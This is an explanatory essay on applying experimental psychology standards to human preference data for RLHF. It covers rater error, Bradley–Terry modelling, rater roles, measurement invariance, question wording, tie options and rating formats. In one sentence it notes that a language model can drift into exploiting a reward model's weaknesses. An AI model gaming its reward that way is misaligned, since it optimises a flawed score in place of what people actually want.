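# Experimental Psychology Standards for Collecting Human Preference Data in Language Model Training

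## How comparison data are collected and what experimental method adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer. A person reads a request and two answers to it, then picks the better answer. Developers gather thousands of these choices and adjust the model until it produces more answers of the preferred sort. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied choices like this for about a century. They know that wording, order and fatigue can change what a person picks, and they have developed standard precautions. Developers of language models borrowed the choice task and a formula for analyzing it, but it is less clear how many of the precautions they borrowed.

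Researchers use "annotator", "labeler", "evaluator" or "crowdworker" for a person who chooses between answers. Below, "rater" covers all of these terms, and a "comparison" is one rater's single judgment of which of two answers to the same request is better.

### From prompt to trained model

RLHF begins with a model that can already follow instructions. Its developers sample prompts, the requests a user might type, and have the model generate two or more answers to each. Lambert (2026) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answers should come from the current model or a closely related one. Models write differently, so comparisons between an unrelated model's answers are less useful for training, and a new model tends to need new comparisons.

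A rater sees the prompt and the answers and marks a preference. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early Anthropic interface used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice of A or B before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

Developers often buy comparison data from vendors who manage the raters. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a judgment from a language model costs less than a cent. A typical contract runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the early batches serve largely to calibrate the instructions.

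The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model generates answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method for statisticians, that developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model because the reward model is imperfect and the language model can otherwise drift into exploiting its weaknesses. The reward model also scores answers that no rater has read, so any systematic distortion in the raters' choices can spread well beyond the pairs they saw.

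Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, the best known of them, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It relies on the same formula for how scores produce choices, so faults in the data affect it too.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence. When software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and code, developers also train on the result of the check. Lambert sees human preferences as mainly shaping style and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule. Raters have no answer key for these qualities.

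### The Bradley–Terry model

Formulas for paired comparisons go back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. The version now standard in RLHF is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. Then d is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so raters should pick A in about 73 of 100 such comparisons. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1 because only the difference counts, so comparisons cannot show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

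To find the scores, developers minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the choices:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all comparisons. A choice to which the model assigned a low probability changes the scores more than one to which it assigned a high probability.

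Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought this formula to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using tasks far simpler than judging prose. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, then compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They took three to five seconds per choice on average.

### What the formula requires of the rater

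If raters choose in the way the formula describes, fitting it recovers the true scores; *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of statistical work showing this. The condition is demanding because each answer must have one score that is the same for every rater and stays constant throughout the working day. When a rater chooses the lower-scoring answer, the reason must be chance, unrelated to which answer was on the left or what the rater had judged a minute earlier.

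*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of rater effects among the model's assumptions and adds that practice often violates them. Liu and colleagues similarly note that the model treats all raters as sharing one preference mechanism, while real raters differ in expertise, attention and values. Preferences can also be cyclical. A rater may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for tone, and no three scores can reproduce that pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers the possibility that some raters have no opinion until they are asked for one, in which case there may be no stable score to find.

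Researchers have modified the formula to account for rater error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The predicted share of choices for the better clip therefore cannot exceed 95%, however large the difference in scores. Other researchers, whose work Liu and colleagues review, multiply the score difference by a reliability number for each rater. With a score difference of 1, a rater whose reliability is 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a rater whose reliability is 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. These changes describe raters who follow a shared ranking with different amounts of random error. They do not account for a rater's bias toward the left-hand answer, because that bias shifts choices in one direction.

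### Random and systematic error

Later calculations use a hypothetical project in which a developer hires 50 raters. Each rater makes 400 comparisons between an answer from model A and an answer from model B, for a total of 20,000. The developer wants to know how often raters prefer A and to train a reward model on their choices. At Lambert's prices of $1 to $10 per comparison, the comparisons alone would cost between $20,000 and $200,000.

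Suppose the two models are equally good. Raters still misread and misclick, and on close pairs they may be effectively guessing. These errors are random and favor A as often as B, so they average out. If the choices are independent, A's share will usually fall between 45% and 55% with 400 choices, and between 49.3% and 50.7% with 20,000.

Now suppose that the software always shows A's answer first, and that raters faced with equally good answers pick the first one 55% of the time. A wins about 11,000 of the 20,000 comparisons. The usual margin of error is still only 0.7 percentage points, so the developer confidently reports that raters prefer A, and the fitted scores give A's answers a false lead of 0.2. Because this error is systematic, doubling the number of comparisons would only narrow the margin around the same wrong figure.

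Collecting more data averages out some labeling errors but not others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement and divides its error into parts due to the item, the rater and the moment. A rater without medical knowledge may misjudge a claim about vitamin D every time it comes up, while a tired rater may get a claim about Venus right once and wrong later. More judgments from the same raters average out momentary slips, but stable leanings average out only with more raters, and only if those raters' leanings differ. The hypothetical project has 20,000 comparisons to average out slips but only 50 raters to average out leanings. If an ambiguous item misleads everyone, the error remains however large the project grows. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all these parts in a dataset where several raters judged how one sentence bears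 on the truth of another, a task with firmer answers than choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

Working conditions could also produce systematic error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters under sustained stress. If stress scatters raters' choices randomly around a stable preference, the error averages out with more data, but a consistent shift in one direction would remain even if the raters never influenced one another. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and no direct evidence from preference data supports it yet.

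Lambert's textbook gives the rule of thumb that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. This may well be right as a comparison, but developers still need to look for bias in human choices. Lambert himself warns that an answer's opening words, length and flattery can all sway raters. A developer who takes the rule at face value will respond to doubtful data by buying more, which reduces the effect of noise but not bias.

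### The standard precautions

Randomization means letting chance decide which rater sees which prompt, in what order, and with which answer first. It guards against confounds, which are features that vary together with the one under study, so that researchers can't separate their effects. For example, if the most experienced raters received all the coding prompts, rater experience would be confounded with subject matter.

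Counterbalancing goes further by ensuring that each model's answers appear equally often in each position. It guards against position bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. Random ordering alone would put model A's answer first in roughly 180 to 220 of one rater's 400 comparisons, whereas counterbalancing puts it first in exactly 200.

A manipulation check tests whether an instruction had its intended effect on raters. A developer who tells raters to ignore length can ask them afterward what they were supposed to judge, to avoid attributing a result to an instruction that nobody understood or remembered. An attention check is an item with a known answer, placed among the real items to detect raters who are not reading.

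The remaining two precautions belong to the planning stage. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Calculating it beforehand guards against running a study so small that it misses a real difference between models. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) contrast power calculation with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the next items to label and collection stops when the model's accuracy levels off or the money runs out. Preregistration is a dated public record of the design and planned analysis, made before anyone sees the data. It guards against researchers trying several analyses and reporting the one whose result they like best.

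### How far a rater resembles a survey respondent

These precautions were developed for experiments and questionnaires, so their use in RLHF depends on whether rating is a similar activity. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that it is. Much like someone filling in a web survey, a rater is paid to read a stimulus and pick from fixed response options. The mental steps should match as well. Survey researchers divide answering into understanding the question, searching memory, forming a judgment and fitting that judgment to the options, and a person can make mistakes or cut corners at any step. They call cutting corners satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of the best answer one could give. "Which response is better?" is usually an opinion question, and answers to opinion questions are especially fragile because people often form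 the opinion on the spot and take cues from the question's context.

Much of the paper consists of hypotheses carried over from surveys, and it presents them as hypotheses. Its clearest test case is an experiment by Christoph Kern and others, who randomly assigned raters to different versions of a screen for labeling tweets. Raters flagged more hate speech and more offensive language when the questions about each appeared on separate screens than when they shared one, and models trained on the separate-screen labels performed better. Across all five versions of the screen, the share of tweets labeled offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, according to the 2026 course. The experiment shows that the design of a labeling screen can change both the data and the model, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for comparisons between two chatbot answers, where the rater has no category such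 as "hate speech" to apply.

Eckman and colleagues also describe how rating differs from answering a survey. Survey respondents answer many different questions and then finish, while raters answer nearly the same question repeatedly and often decide when to stop. Respondents mostly report on themselves and raters mostly judge something external, although comparisons for RLHF fall somewhere in between. Surveys are used to estimate what share of a population holds a view, whereas developers want patterns that predict judgments on answers nobody has rated yet. This last difference can limit the use of random ordering, which keeps any single sequence from affecting all raters in the same way but is incompatible with active learning, where the algorithm sets the order.

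Raters also work for longer than survey respondents, who may spend twenty minutes on a survey. A professional rater can work on comparisons for weeks or months, long enough to grow more skilled or more bored, and survey research gives little guidance on which effect will be stronger. Raters also follow written company guidelines, which can be long and full of priorities and corner cases. Training can go well beyond handing over these guidelines. According to Eckman and colleagues in the 2026 course, it is better to let raters flag ambiguities early and to admit them only once they have passed a "gold set" of items with agreed answers.

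A company that trains raters to apply its guidelines treats them more like examiners who mark to a common scheme than like poll respondents, whose differences are what the poll is meant to measure. According to Lambert, it is an open question whether professional raters follow such instructions or their own values. If they follow the guidelines, disagreement between two raters is mostly error, and more training should reduce it. If they report their own preferences, the disagreement is part of what the developer set out to learn, and training would remove it from the data.

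## Deciding what a rater's choice is meant to measure

Whether raters apply a policy or report their own views depends partly on how detailed the developer's guidelines are. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups, which all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Raters who answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" agreed with one another 74% of the time on average. Raters who used detailed guidelines to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech agreed 94% of the time. A third group answered the criteria question with only a short definition and agreed about 73% of the time. Asking for a policy judgment therefore had little effect on agreement without detailed guidelines.

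Röttger and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance whether they want to survey opinion or encode one rule, because data collected without that decision are poorly suited to either purpose. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, goes further and asks why a developer who disagrees with a rater should change anything.

### Three roles for raters

Under the first role, extension, the developer has no such reason. Raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, and the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022. Its developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they chose raters partly for their agreement with the researchers.

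In the second role, a rater's choice is evidence of something the rater knows and the designers do not. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people find a lyric offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence of either kind are making a mistake.

Under the third, authority, the raters' choice counts because of who they are. A representative group settles a question somewhat as a small legislature would, and the developer accepts the result even if it would have chosen differently. One objection is that the raters are not really independent, because the company picks them, writes the question and pays for the work. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies that then operate independently. This shows that a group can be independent of the organization that created it, but the raters are not independent if the company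 can still discard results it dislikes.

### What each role requires

If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, the best raters are those who most reliably predict what the designers would say. If their choices are meant as evidence about facts, the best raters are people who know the subject. To learn a community's views, a developer needs a representative group from that community or people who are unusually good at judging what its members think. If raters are meant to have the authority to decide, they need to be selected representatively, because nobody elected them and they have little other claim to that authority.

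Raters can infer their role from the instructions. Asking which answer best fits company policy suggests that they should apply the company's judgment (extension), asking whether most people would be offended suggests that they should provide evidence, and asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer suggests that they have the authority to decide. The role they infer can change their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier findings that raters who expect their responses to shape a learning system sometimes override their own judgments to instill norms in it. Doing so is legitimate for raters with authority, but it makes their answers an unreliable estimate of what they themselves prefer.

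Suppose that 30 of the 50 raters in the hypothetical project favor detailed answers, while the other 20 and the designers favor brief ones. Screening raters by their agreement with the designers' labels would remove most of the 30. That is the intended result under extension but a problem under authority, because the screening has turned a 40% minority into a large majority and the company can still say that human raters chose the result. Coyne warns that such descriptions can appear to shift responsibility for a model's behavior away from designers who in fact kept control.

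The roles also differ in what to do when raters disagree. For a factual question, a majority vote can be more accurate than any one rater. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 5 is right 68% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, a majority of 25 is right 15% of the time.

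If raters' choices are meant to measure a community's view, and 60% of raters prefer one answer, that share is itself the finding. It corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of about 0.4, whereas a majority label would train the reward model to predict that the answer always wins. If raters are instead given the authority to decide, majority rule is a defensible way to settle a dispute, particularly if the losing side can win on other questions, though whether it is fair to a permanent minority is a moral question.

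The table below applies this reasoning to the standard precautions. The precautions in the last row apply to all four purposes, because neither an answer's position on the screen nor a rater's inattention is informative for any of them.

| Standard | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test raters against designers' labels | Yes | Only where the answer is verified | No | No |
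| Treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Recruit a representative sample | No | No, recruit for expertise | Usually | Yes |
| Reduce disagreement to a majority label | Usually | Usually | No, keep the shares | Depends on fairness |
| Counterbalance order, check attention, repeat some comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some roles can be combined. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight both as evidence and because of how the court chose the jurors. But using raters as an extension of the designers conflicts with treating them as an authority, because selecting and correcting raters to match the designers removes the independence that authority needs.

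Coyne would assign roles by topic: extension for tone, which is largely the company's own business; evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness; and authority for political controversies. The question "Which response is better?" combines all four qualities in one choice. Asking about each separately would require 80,000 judgments instead of the hypothetical project's 20,000, or leave 5,000 for each quality. The developer would also have to decide how much each quality counts, a question Coyne acknowledges is unresolved. But with a single overall question, each rater makes that decision privately.

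### What "helpful" can mean

Anthropic's early RLHF researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne classes this as evidence, partly because the researchers appealed to the wisdom of the crowd. That appeal is weaker if the raters are answering different questions.

A question's construct is the quality the developer wants it to measure, and validity is the degree to which the answers capture that construct. The word "helpful" may refer to several constructs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of three raters who take it to mean informative, emotionally supportive and actionable, respectively. Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job. Answer A lists the steps for claiming unemployment benefits, and answer B offers sympathy and asks how they are coping. A rater who wants actionable answers will pick A every time they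 see this comparison, and a rater who wants support will pick B every time. Repeating the comparison can identify raters with no settled opinion, but it would not show that these two are judging different qualities.

Suppose 25 raters in the hypothetical project look for actionable answers and pick model A in 80% of their 10,000 comparisons, while the other 25 look for support and pick it in 30% of their 10,000. Model A wins 11,000 of the 20,000 comparisons, or 55%, which is the same total that a fixed answer order produced earlier and describes neither group. The developer might train the model to adapt to different users if the groups value different things, but should fix the question if they only interpreted the word differently.

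Even raters who agree on what a criterion means may not be able to judge it by reading. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, collected 5,584 comparisons of step-by-step plans written by language models and 4,388 attempts by users to answer questions with such plans. Preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped, and users succeeded about as often with plans they disliked as with plans they liked. Brevity and similarity to the question were strongly linked to preference but did not predict success. A developer who wants answers that work would therefore do better to measure success directly, at least for tasks like these.

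A definition of a quality should state what counts as having more of it. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a hate-speech scale that runs from supportive speech through insult and dehumanization to calls for genocide, with questions aimed at different points along it. A developer could similarly define helpfulness as how far an answer enables the user to complete the task, and ask about emotional support separately.

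### Testing whether raters share a construct

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question works in the same way for everyone. As Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, define it, the link between people's responses and the underlying quality must not depend on their group or on the occasion. For a comparison, this means:

P(A chosen, given d and the rater's group) = P(A chosen, given d)

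Here d is the true difference in helpfulness between the two answers. Once we know d, knowing whether the rater is a nurse or a programmer should not improve our prediction of the rater's choice.

The traditional test is a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying qualities that explain the responses to many questions. It needs several questions about each answer, so a developer would have to add ratings of, say, clarity, warmth and practical use for a sample of the data. The researcher then fits a series of models, each forcing the groups to be more alike, and checks whether the fit gets significantly worse:

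- **Configural invariance:** the same questions cluster together in every group. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, failure here can mean that the groups are being measured on different constructs.
- **Metric invariance:** each question is tied equally strongly to the underlying quality.
- **Scalar invariance:** the same level of the quality also produces the same average response. *Measurement invariance of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire* explains that a gap between groups can then count as a real difference, not a different understanding of the question.
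- **Strict invariance:** the leftover variation in responses is equal as well.

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, ran this test on 170 raters, who answered detailed questions about hateful and neutral posts. Between older and younger raters, only strict invariance failed. Sang and Stanton conclude that the age groups hold different beliefs about such content, but it seems safer to conclude only that the questions worked similarly on average and the responses scattered differently. Only 27 raters fell outside the youngest age group, and the study used very few posts. A failed strict test is also a poor reason to discard data because, as Van De Schoot and colleagues note, exact equality rarely holds in practice and newer methods tolerate small differences between groups.

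Differential item functioning analysis examines one question at a time. *Extending the PROMIS item bank*, a study of a health questionnaire, describes such differences as occurring when people with the same level of the underlying trait, but from different groups, have different probabilities of giving a response. A version for comparisons could use this formula:

ln(odds of choosing A) = a + b·d + c·g + e·(d × g)

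The value of g is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If c differs from zero, one group favors A more than the other at every level of d. If e differs from zero, the gap between the groups changes with d. When a, c and e are zero and b is one, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Suppose two answers are equally helpful, but nurses (g = 1) choose A 60% of the time and programmers (g = 0) choose it 45% of the time. The estimate of c would be about 0.6, which suggests that something other than helpfulness accounts for the difference between the groups.

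The developer needs a measure of d that is independent of the choices under test, such as users' success with each answer. With 20,000 comparisons, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so it also helps to set a minimum size for the differences that count. The PROMIS researchers set theirs at a 2% change in a measure of model fit. The analysis can compare only the groups that a developer thinks to define, and it does not show why they differ.

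High agreement does not guarantee that ratings measure what they are meant to, either. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments on the hate-speech scale. On the question about violence, the models agreed closely, scoring 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet a higher choice among the five response options did not consistently mark a more hateful comment.

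Cognitive interviews can uncover why answers differ. The interviewer asks someone a question, then asks how they understood it and why they gave that answer. For *Design and Analysis of Cognitive Interviews for Comparative Multinational Testing*, Miller, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2011) coordinated 135 of these interviews in seven countries. They looked first for problems within each interview, then for patterns across interviews, and finally for patterns specific to one group. One difference arose because the Portuguese translation of a question about the income tax authorities had mistakenly left out income tax.

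Miller and colleagues also report that European survey respondents in newer democracies tended to associate "democracy" with free elections, while those in older ones thought of civil rights and liberties. Ten interviews about the job-loss example could reveal a similar split over "helpful", but they could not show how common each reading was among all 50 raters.

### Whether the standards apply to trained employees

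A company might object that its raters are employees applying a policy, so standards developed for opinion surveys are irrelevant. The 94% agreement among raters with detailed guidelines gives the objection some support. Under extension, the company does not want a rater's personal opinion.

But an employee applying a policy still reads one answer first and still gets tired, and neither should affect the label, so counterbalancing and attention checks are needed despite the objection. Reliability matters even more, because two people applying the same policy to the same answer should reach the same result. Even experienced raters may disagree. Sang and Stanton cite a study of expert content moderators whose agreement was only 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

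The wording of the question also matters. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, apartment pets and online comments. Some raters checked only for features the rules prohibited, such as a large dog, and the researchers inferred violations from their answers. Others saw the rule and judged directly whether something broke it. Checking for features produced more violations than direct judgment did, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Telling the feature-checkers about the setting did not remove the difference. These raters were crowdworkers, and training might narrow the gap, but a company would be wise to ask raters for the same judgment it wants the model to make.

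Fifty employees can apply a company's rules without being a representative sample of the public. Röttger and colleagues still recommend a varied group, because guidelines have gaps that raters fill with personal judgment. Variety helps the company notice those gaps, but it does not make the raters representative of a wider population. The company can use their choices to measure how well model A follows the policy, but to claim that users prefer model A, it needs a representative sample of users.

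## Wording the question and checking that raters understood it

Even after a developer has decided what the choices should measure, small changes in the wording of the question can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites an example from surveys, where people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising on television than when asked whether it should "allow" it.

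### One overall question or several

Survey researchers advise against asking about two things in one question, because nobody can tell which one the respondent answered. "Which response is better?" has this problem because it can ask about several qualities at once. Separate questions avoid it, but they cost more and their order can affect the answers.

In the tweet-labeling experiment by Kern and colleagues, raters flagged more tweets on separate screens than on a single one, and the order of the labeling tasks also affected the results. Raters who checked all their tweets for hate speech first, then for offensive language, marked 33.5% as hate speech and 54.4% as offensive. Those who worked in the reverse order marked 31.8% as hate speech and 59.0% as offensive. Raters flagged each category less often when it came second, perhaps because they were tired. A developer who asks about accuracy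 and tone separately should therefore vary which comes first.

Raters may not judge qualities separately even when asked about each in its own question. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, so a question about accuracy may partly measure how confident the answer sounds.

Developers can also keep one question and tell raters which criteria take priority. This requires no extra judgments and lets the developer decide how to weight the criteria. For *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters put correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break a tie. For *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, students read a list of features relevant to each prompt, picked the five most important and then chose an answer. They agreed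 on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons, but no group chose without the list, so we can't tell whether it helped.

In the hypothetical project, the developer could ask one question with stated priorities for all 20,000 comparisons and add the four separate questions for a random 1,000 of them. This would take 4,000 extra judgments and show which qualities raters' overall choices tend to follow.

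### Allowing raters to have no preference

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when survey researchers add an "I don't know" option. Some people evidently give an opinion only because the form requires one. However, satisficing raters may use a tie option to avoid reading.

Data on chatbot answers suggest that most ties are informative. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The median share of ties was 11.4% across pairs of models, but 21.1% for closely matched pairs. If users chose ties mostly out of laziness, ties should be about as common for mismatched models as for closely matched ones. Arena users are volunteers, though, and paid raters with a quota might behave differently.

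In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house raters and outside raters compared the same 209 pairs of answers, judging whether one answer was better than, the same as or worse than the other. The two groups gave the same judgment on 70% of pairs and opposite judgments on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other did not. A forced choice would have hidden that most of their disagreement was about whether the answers differed at all.

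Forcing raters to choose between equal answers adds noise, as *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) argues for AI judges. If raters who cannot tell two answers apart default to the first or the longer one, the result is a systematic error, which would be worse than noise.

The instructions for the tie option matter as well. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, told raters to choose "both are equal" only if necessary, but the same option also covered pairs they could not analyze and pairs in which both answers were garbage, so analysts cannot separate these cases afterward. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a format with distinct "both good" and "both bad" options, which record whether tied answers were good or bad. Bradley–Terry scores cannot show this. Adding a "cannot judge" option would also be sensible.

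The developer then has to decide how to count the ties. Suppose raters in the hypothetical project mark 4,000 comparisons as ties and pick model A in 8,800 of the other 16,000. Dropping the ties gives A a 55% share, while counting each as half a vote gives it 54%. Dropping them makes the models look further apart than they are. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, dropped ties before training a reward model, but a tie can also contribute to the loss:

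loss for a tie = −½ ln P(A preferred to B) − ½ ln P(B preferred to A)

This loss is lowest when both probabilities are 50%, so a tie pulls the two scores together.

### Strength of preference

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the degree of preference among the things a plain comparison leaves out. A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" recovers some of this information, but survey respondents use scales differently, and some avoid the ends altogether. One rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so the direction of a preference is easier to compare across raters than its strength.

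There is little evidence on which format works best. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, randomly assigned 15 raters to a two-way choice, a five-point scale or sliders for support and opposition. Agreement between raters was 0.67, 0.72 and 0.79, respectively. With only five raters per format, a couple of unusually careful people could account for the differences. Du also measured agreement on the sliders by the distance between settings, so two raters who lean slightly in opposite directions count as nearly agreeing on the sliders but as disagreeing in a two-way choice.

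I would collect ratings of preference strength where doing so takes little extra effort, but interpret each rating relative to that rater's other answers, for example to find the pairs that the rater considered close.

### Ratings or comparisons

A rater can also score each answer separately, say from 1 to 7, and the developer can infer that the rater prefers the answer with the higher score. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that the same person may choose A over B yet rate B higher. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give but are poor at separating items of similar quality.

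Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the answers one at a time, and 13 others compared them in pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format, and the two formats agreed on only 40.6% of pairs. The table breaks down all 500 pairs.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favor the same answer | 27.3% |
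| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% |
| Comparison ties, ratings pick a winner | 17.5% |
| The formats favor opposite answers | 14.2% |

Most of the often-quoted disagreement of about 60% therefore comes from pairs that were tied in one format but not the other. But when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Two unrelated formats would have matched on about 33% of pairs, so the observed agreement of 40.6% shows only a weak relationship.

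It is less clear that the format caused the mismatch. Different people used each format, and people using the same format often disagreed too. In the comparisons, a fourth rater matched the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. Bansal and colleagues also had raters score two answers side by side, and the resulting preferences conflicted with those from separate ratings 58% of the time. They infer that raters attend to different qualities when they see both answers. They may be right, but the study did not include a second round of separate ratings, which might have conflicted with the first nearly as often.

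Later tests have mostly used AI judges, which at least lets the same judge use both formats. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found widespread inconsistency between scores and comparisons in every model it tested, particularly on harder items. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 7,000 pairs and helps explain the ties, since coarse scores hid differences that the judge could detect. In 3,662 of the pairs, the judge gave equal scores to answers that differed in quality according to a reference standard. When it compared those answers directly, it nearly always picked one, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

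Some evidence from human raters suggests that the comparison itself affects what people look for. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), raters compared answers to the same prompt and answers to different prompts. When they chose between rejected answers to different prompts, they explained their choices in terms of accuracy, which they had not emphasized when comparing answers to the same prompt.

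Ratings also depend on each person's standards. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of trained raters gave identical scores on a five-point scale only 52.2% of the time, even though they had a detailed rubric and a reference answer. They tended to agree on which answers were poor but not on which were very good.

Comparisons seem the better default for training, with some ratings to show whether the winning answers are any good. The hypothetical project could also run the test that Bansal and colleagues did not. Each of the 50 raters would separately rate both answers from 20 of their earlier comparisons and repeat another 20 comparisons unchanged. If the ratings conflict with the original choices more often than the repeated comparisons do, the change in format is a likely cause. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of AI raters, treats this kind of variation as part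 of the uncertainty in a result, and developers could do the same with human data.

### Asking for a reason

Asking raters to explain their choices, in writing or aloud, can reveal that they misread the question. It can also change their choices, because people asked to justify a preference may favor whatever is easiest to put into words. *PARIKSHA* required raters to spend 20 to 35 seconds on every choice explaining aloud why they picked one answer and rejected the other. In the hypothetical project, that would add 111 to 194 hours of talking. Bansal and colleagues asked for explanations only in a small qualitative study and removed the explanation form for large-scale collection.

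These projects used raters' reasons to interpret their choices but did not test whether giving a reason changed those choices. A developer could test this by asking raters for reasons on a random 5% of comparisons and checking whether their choices differ from those on the rest.

### What raters believe about the system

Raters also bring beliefs about the system they are training, and the instructions can change those beliefs. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, note that RLHF raters are told in advance how to interpret "good" behavior. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that unclear instructions can systematically bias feedback.

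Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people's choices depend on how capable they think a system is. A cliff road may be the best route for a skilled driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver, so a rater's choice of route should depend on the driver. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One watched a simulated self-driving car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips that all showed legal driving. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

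Participants who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce). The paper classes the effect as small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the crash group was more likely to give the more cautious answers, by 31 percentage points over the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not establish which video changed people's answers.

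The exclusions make the result less certain. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, which required them to strongly prefer good driving, with extreme confidence, over both a crash and running a red light. The researchers then randomly removed eight people to leave 46 in each group, although their statistical test does not need equal groups. They analyzed only the answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The videos could have affected confidence, so the remaining groups might differ for reasons other than what they believed about the car.

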